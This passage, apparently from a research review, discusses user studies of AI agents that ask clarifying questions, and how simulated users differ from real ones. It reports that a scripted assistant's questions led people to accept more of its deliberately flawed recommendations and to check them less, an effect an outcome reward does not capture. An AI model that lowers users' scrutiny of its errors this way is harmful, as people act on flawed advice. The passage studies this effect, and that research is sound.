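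Sun and colleagues tested their PPP agent with 33 people who had programming experience. Participants worked on issues from SWE-bench Verified with the PPP agent, the untrained Seed-OSS model or GPT-5.

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used a scripted assistant so they could control its mistakes. It helped 180 people with everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half answered two questions before each recommendation, and the other half received each recommendation immediately. Each person saw three recommendations, two of which broke a stated requirement.

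| Study | Compared with | Time | Quality of the result | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | The original model | 10.4% less | 56.9% of people rated their document very good, compared with 39.3% | 17.6% higher |
| Sun and colleagues | Untrained Seed-OSS; GPT-5 | – | 71.0% of issues resolved, compared with 70.0% and 85% | 3.75, compared with 3.45 and 3.79 |
| Zheng and colleagues | The same assistant without questions | 55 seconds reading each answer, compared with 81 | The same number of planted errors | 5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9 |

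The numbers from Sun and colleagues need particular caution because the number of sessions is unclear. Thirty-three participants with one task and one agent each would produce 33 sessions, but the paper reports 300 evaluation tasks, 100 for each agent. A figure such as 71.0% could come from 100 sessions, but not the 67.7% reported for how often the PPP agent followed the user's preferences. Without a clear count, readers cannot tell how much of a difference is due to chance.

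### Whether people want fewer questions

The PPP agent asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for GPT-5 and Seed-OSS. Participants said the PPP agent asked roughly the right number of questions in 79% of cases, and they often said the other two asked too few. But they complained when the PPP agent asked generic questions or kept asking for details they didn't have.

In Zheng and colleagues' study, only 17% of the people who answered questions agreed that doing so took extra effort. The questions had been selected for relevance, and each had two options to choose from. In the writing study, by contrast, a participant complained that the model that had been prompted to ask questions repeated "the same questions over and over". These reactions fit the ratings of recorded conversations described earlier, where the value of a question mattered more to annotators than the effort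 of reading it.

However, users' tolerance for questions may not last. Wu and colleagues' conversations averaged 28 minutes, and Zheng and colleagues' participants typically finished in 17. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users use the tool for an average of 20 hours a week. People who are happy to answer two questions in a paid experiment may be less happy to answer fifty in a week.

### Whether people get better results when asked

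The writing study gives the most favorable evidence, but participants rated the quality of their own documents. The trained model also made suggestions, so questions may account for only part of the improvement. People spent 15.6% less time with the trained model than with the model prompted to ask more. This implies that they spent about 6% longer with the prompted model than with the original, so prompting alone did not save time.

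People were more satisfied with the PPP agent than with Seed-OSS, the untrained model, but resolved almost the same share of issues with each. GPT-5 resolved 14 percentage points more issues than PPP and received about the same overall rating. "Resolved" probably means something looser here than passing the benchmark's tests, because Seed-OSS resolved 70.0% of issues with people but only about 56% in simulation, even when it had the precise report.

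Zheng and colleagues show that questions can also make people less careful. People who answered questions accepted 76% of the correct recommendations unchanged, compared with 61% in the other group. But they also accepted 52% of the flawed ones, compared with 39%. They spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers and felt less need to double-check them, although they did not report trusting it more.

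In one scenario, a person needs a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant asks whether they want to install it themselves, and they say yes. It then recommends a lock that is suited to self-installation but takes two weeks to arrive, which is too late for the deadline.

People accepted 60% of recommendations when the error was about a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was about another topic. People who answered no questions accepted a similar share to the latter, 39%. People may have been less likely to check a topic if they felt the assistant had already dealt with it. They may also have liked that part of the answer more because it matched their stated preference. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

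The questions did reduce requests to change a recommendation based on personal preference, from 19% to 11%. But they would reduce the number of errors that people accept only if they improved the answers enough to offset the weaker checking. At these acceptance rates, the share of flawed answers would have to fall by more than a quarter (0.39/0.52 = 0.75). An outcome reward would not capture this effect, because it scores the agent's work and not how carefully the user reviews it.

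Asking the user produces large gains in simulation, but this has not been tested as directly with people. None of these three studies gave people the same tool-using agent with and without the ask action.

### How people differ from simulated users

In one of Zhou and colleagues' customer-service tasks, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human user typed only a name and zip code. Later, when asked which order it was, they answered "I am not sure." The simulated user, GPT-4o, replied in full sentences and said at once that it did not remember the order number. The human user took eight turns, and the simulated user took three.

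Across all the tasks, 49% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite phrases, compared with 15.3% of people's. GPT-4o expressed uncertainty in 14.6% of its messages, compared with 7.3% of people's. People therefore answer differently from GPT-4o, but these measures don't cover whether they leave more questions unanswered.

Seshadri and colleagues found that real users asked questions of their own in 9.8% of turns, about half the rate of simulated users. They also examined 45 failed conversations with real users and 45 with simulated users. The user alone caused 62.2% of the failures with real users and 40.0% of those in simulation, while the agent alone caused 24.5% and 48.9%, respectively. An agent trained in simulation may therefore get too little practice in recovering from a user's misunderstanding.

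Seshadri and colleagues also chose tasks by how often the agent had succeeded in five simulated runs. With US participants, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never solved in simulation, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had solved in three of the five runs. Chance explains part of the rise from 0% to 30.8%, because an agent can fail five times in a row on a task it sometimes solves. It is a poor explanation for the drop from 60% to 39.0%, because the average over all the simulated tasks was about 68%, and repeating the simulation would probably have moved the score up toward that average.

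*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) built simulated users from 89 recorded coding sessions. Each simulated user has a list of what the real developer wanted, what would satisfy them, and what prompted each request, so it can respond when a new agent takes a different path. A language model scored how closely the simulated users' replies matched the real developers'. The average was 53.2 out of 100, the best of the simulators tested. In 33.1% of the replayed sessions, the simulated user asked for something before the real developer had, and in 52.2% it asked for work that the developer never requested.

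Sixteen people who use coding agents read replies written by simulations of themselves. They marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them.

A benchmark can rank agents correctly even if its simulated users are unrealistic. Kim and colleagues ranked five models on 58 tasks and compared the order with Agent Arena, a ranking based on real users' coding sessions. The two rankings agreed on nine of the ten pairs of models. SWE-Together, an earlier benchmark with simulated users, agreed with Agent Arena on eight pairs, and DeepSWE, a benchmark with no user, agreed on seven. With only five models, these differences are too small to show which method is best.

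The best agent also depended on how the user worked. GPT-6 Sol ranked first when none of the user's requests depended on events during the session, and fourth when some did. The studies by Zhou et al. and Seshadri et al. each had people talk to only one agent, so neither can show whether people would rank customer-service agents differently.

### Whether training with simulated users carries over

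The writing study is encouraging because its model trained with GPT-4o-mini playing the user and still did better than the original model with real people. The evidence from PPP is more mixed. The habit of asking clearly carried over, but the agent also asked people more high-effort questions than the other two agents, although such questions had stayed rare in its training. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to a difference between the effort estimated in simulation and the effort real users had to make. Their simulated user also had the full bug report, which may explain why the agent kept asking people for details they didn't have.

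Training with more realistic simulated users may help agents work with real people. In the 36-participant experiment described earlier, the agent that had also learned from reluctant simulated users did better with people. However, it learned by imitation, so the experiment does not show whether reinforcement learning would have the same effect.
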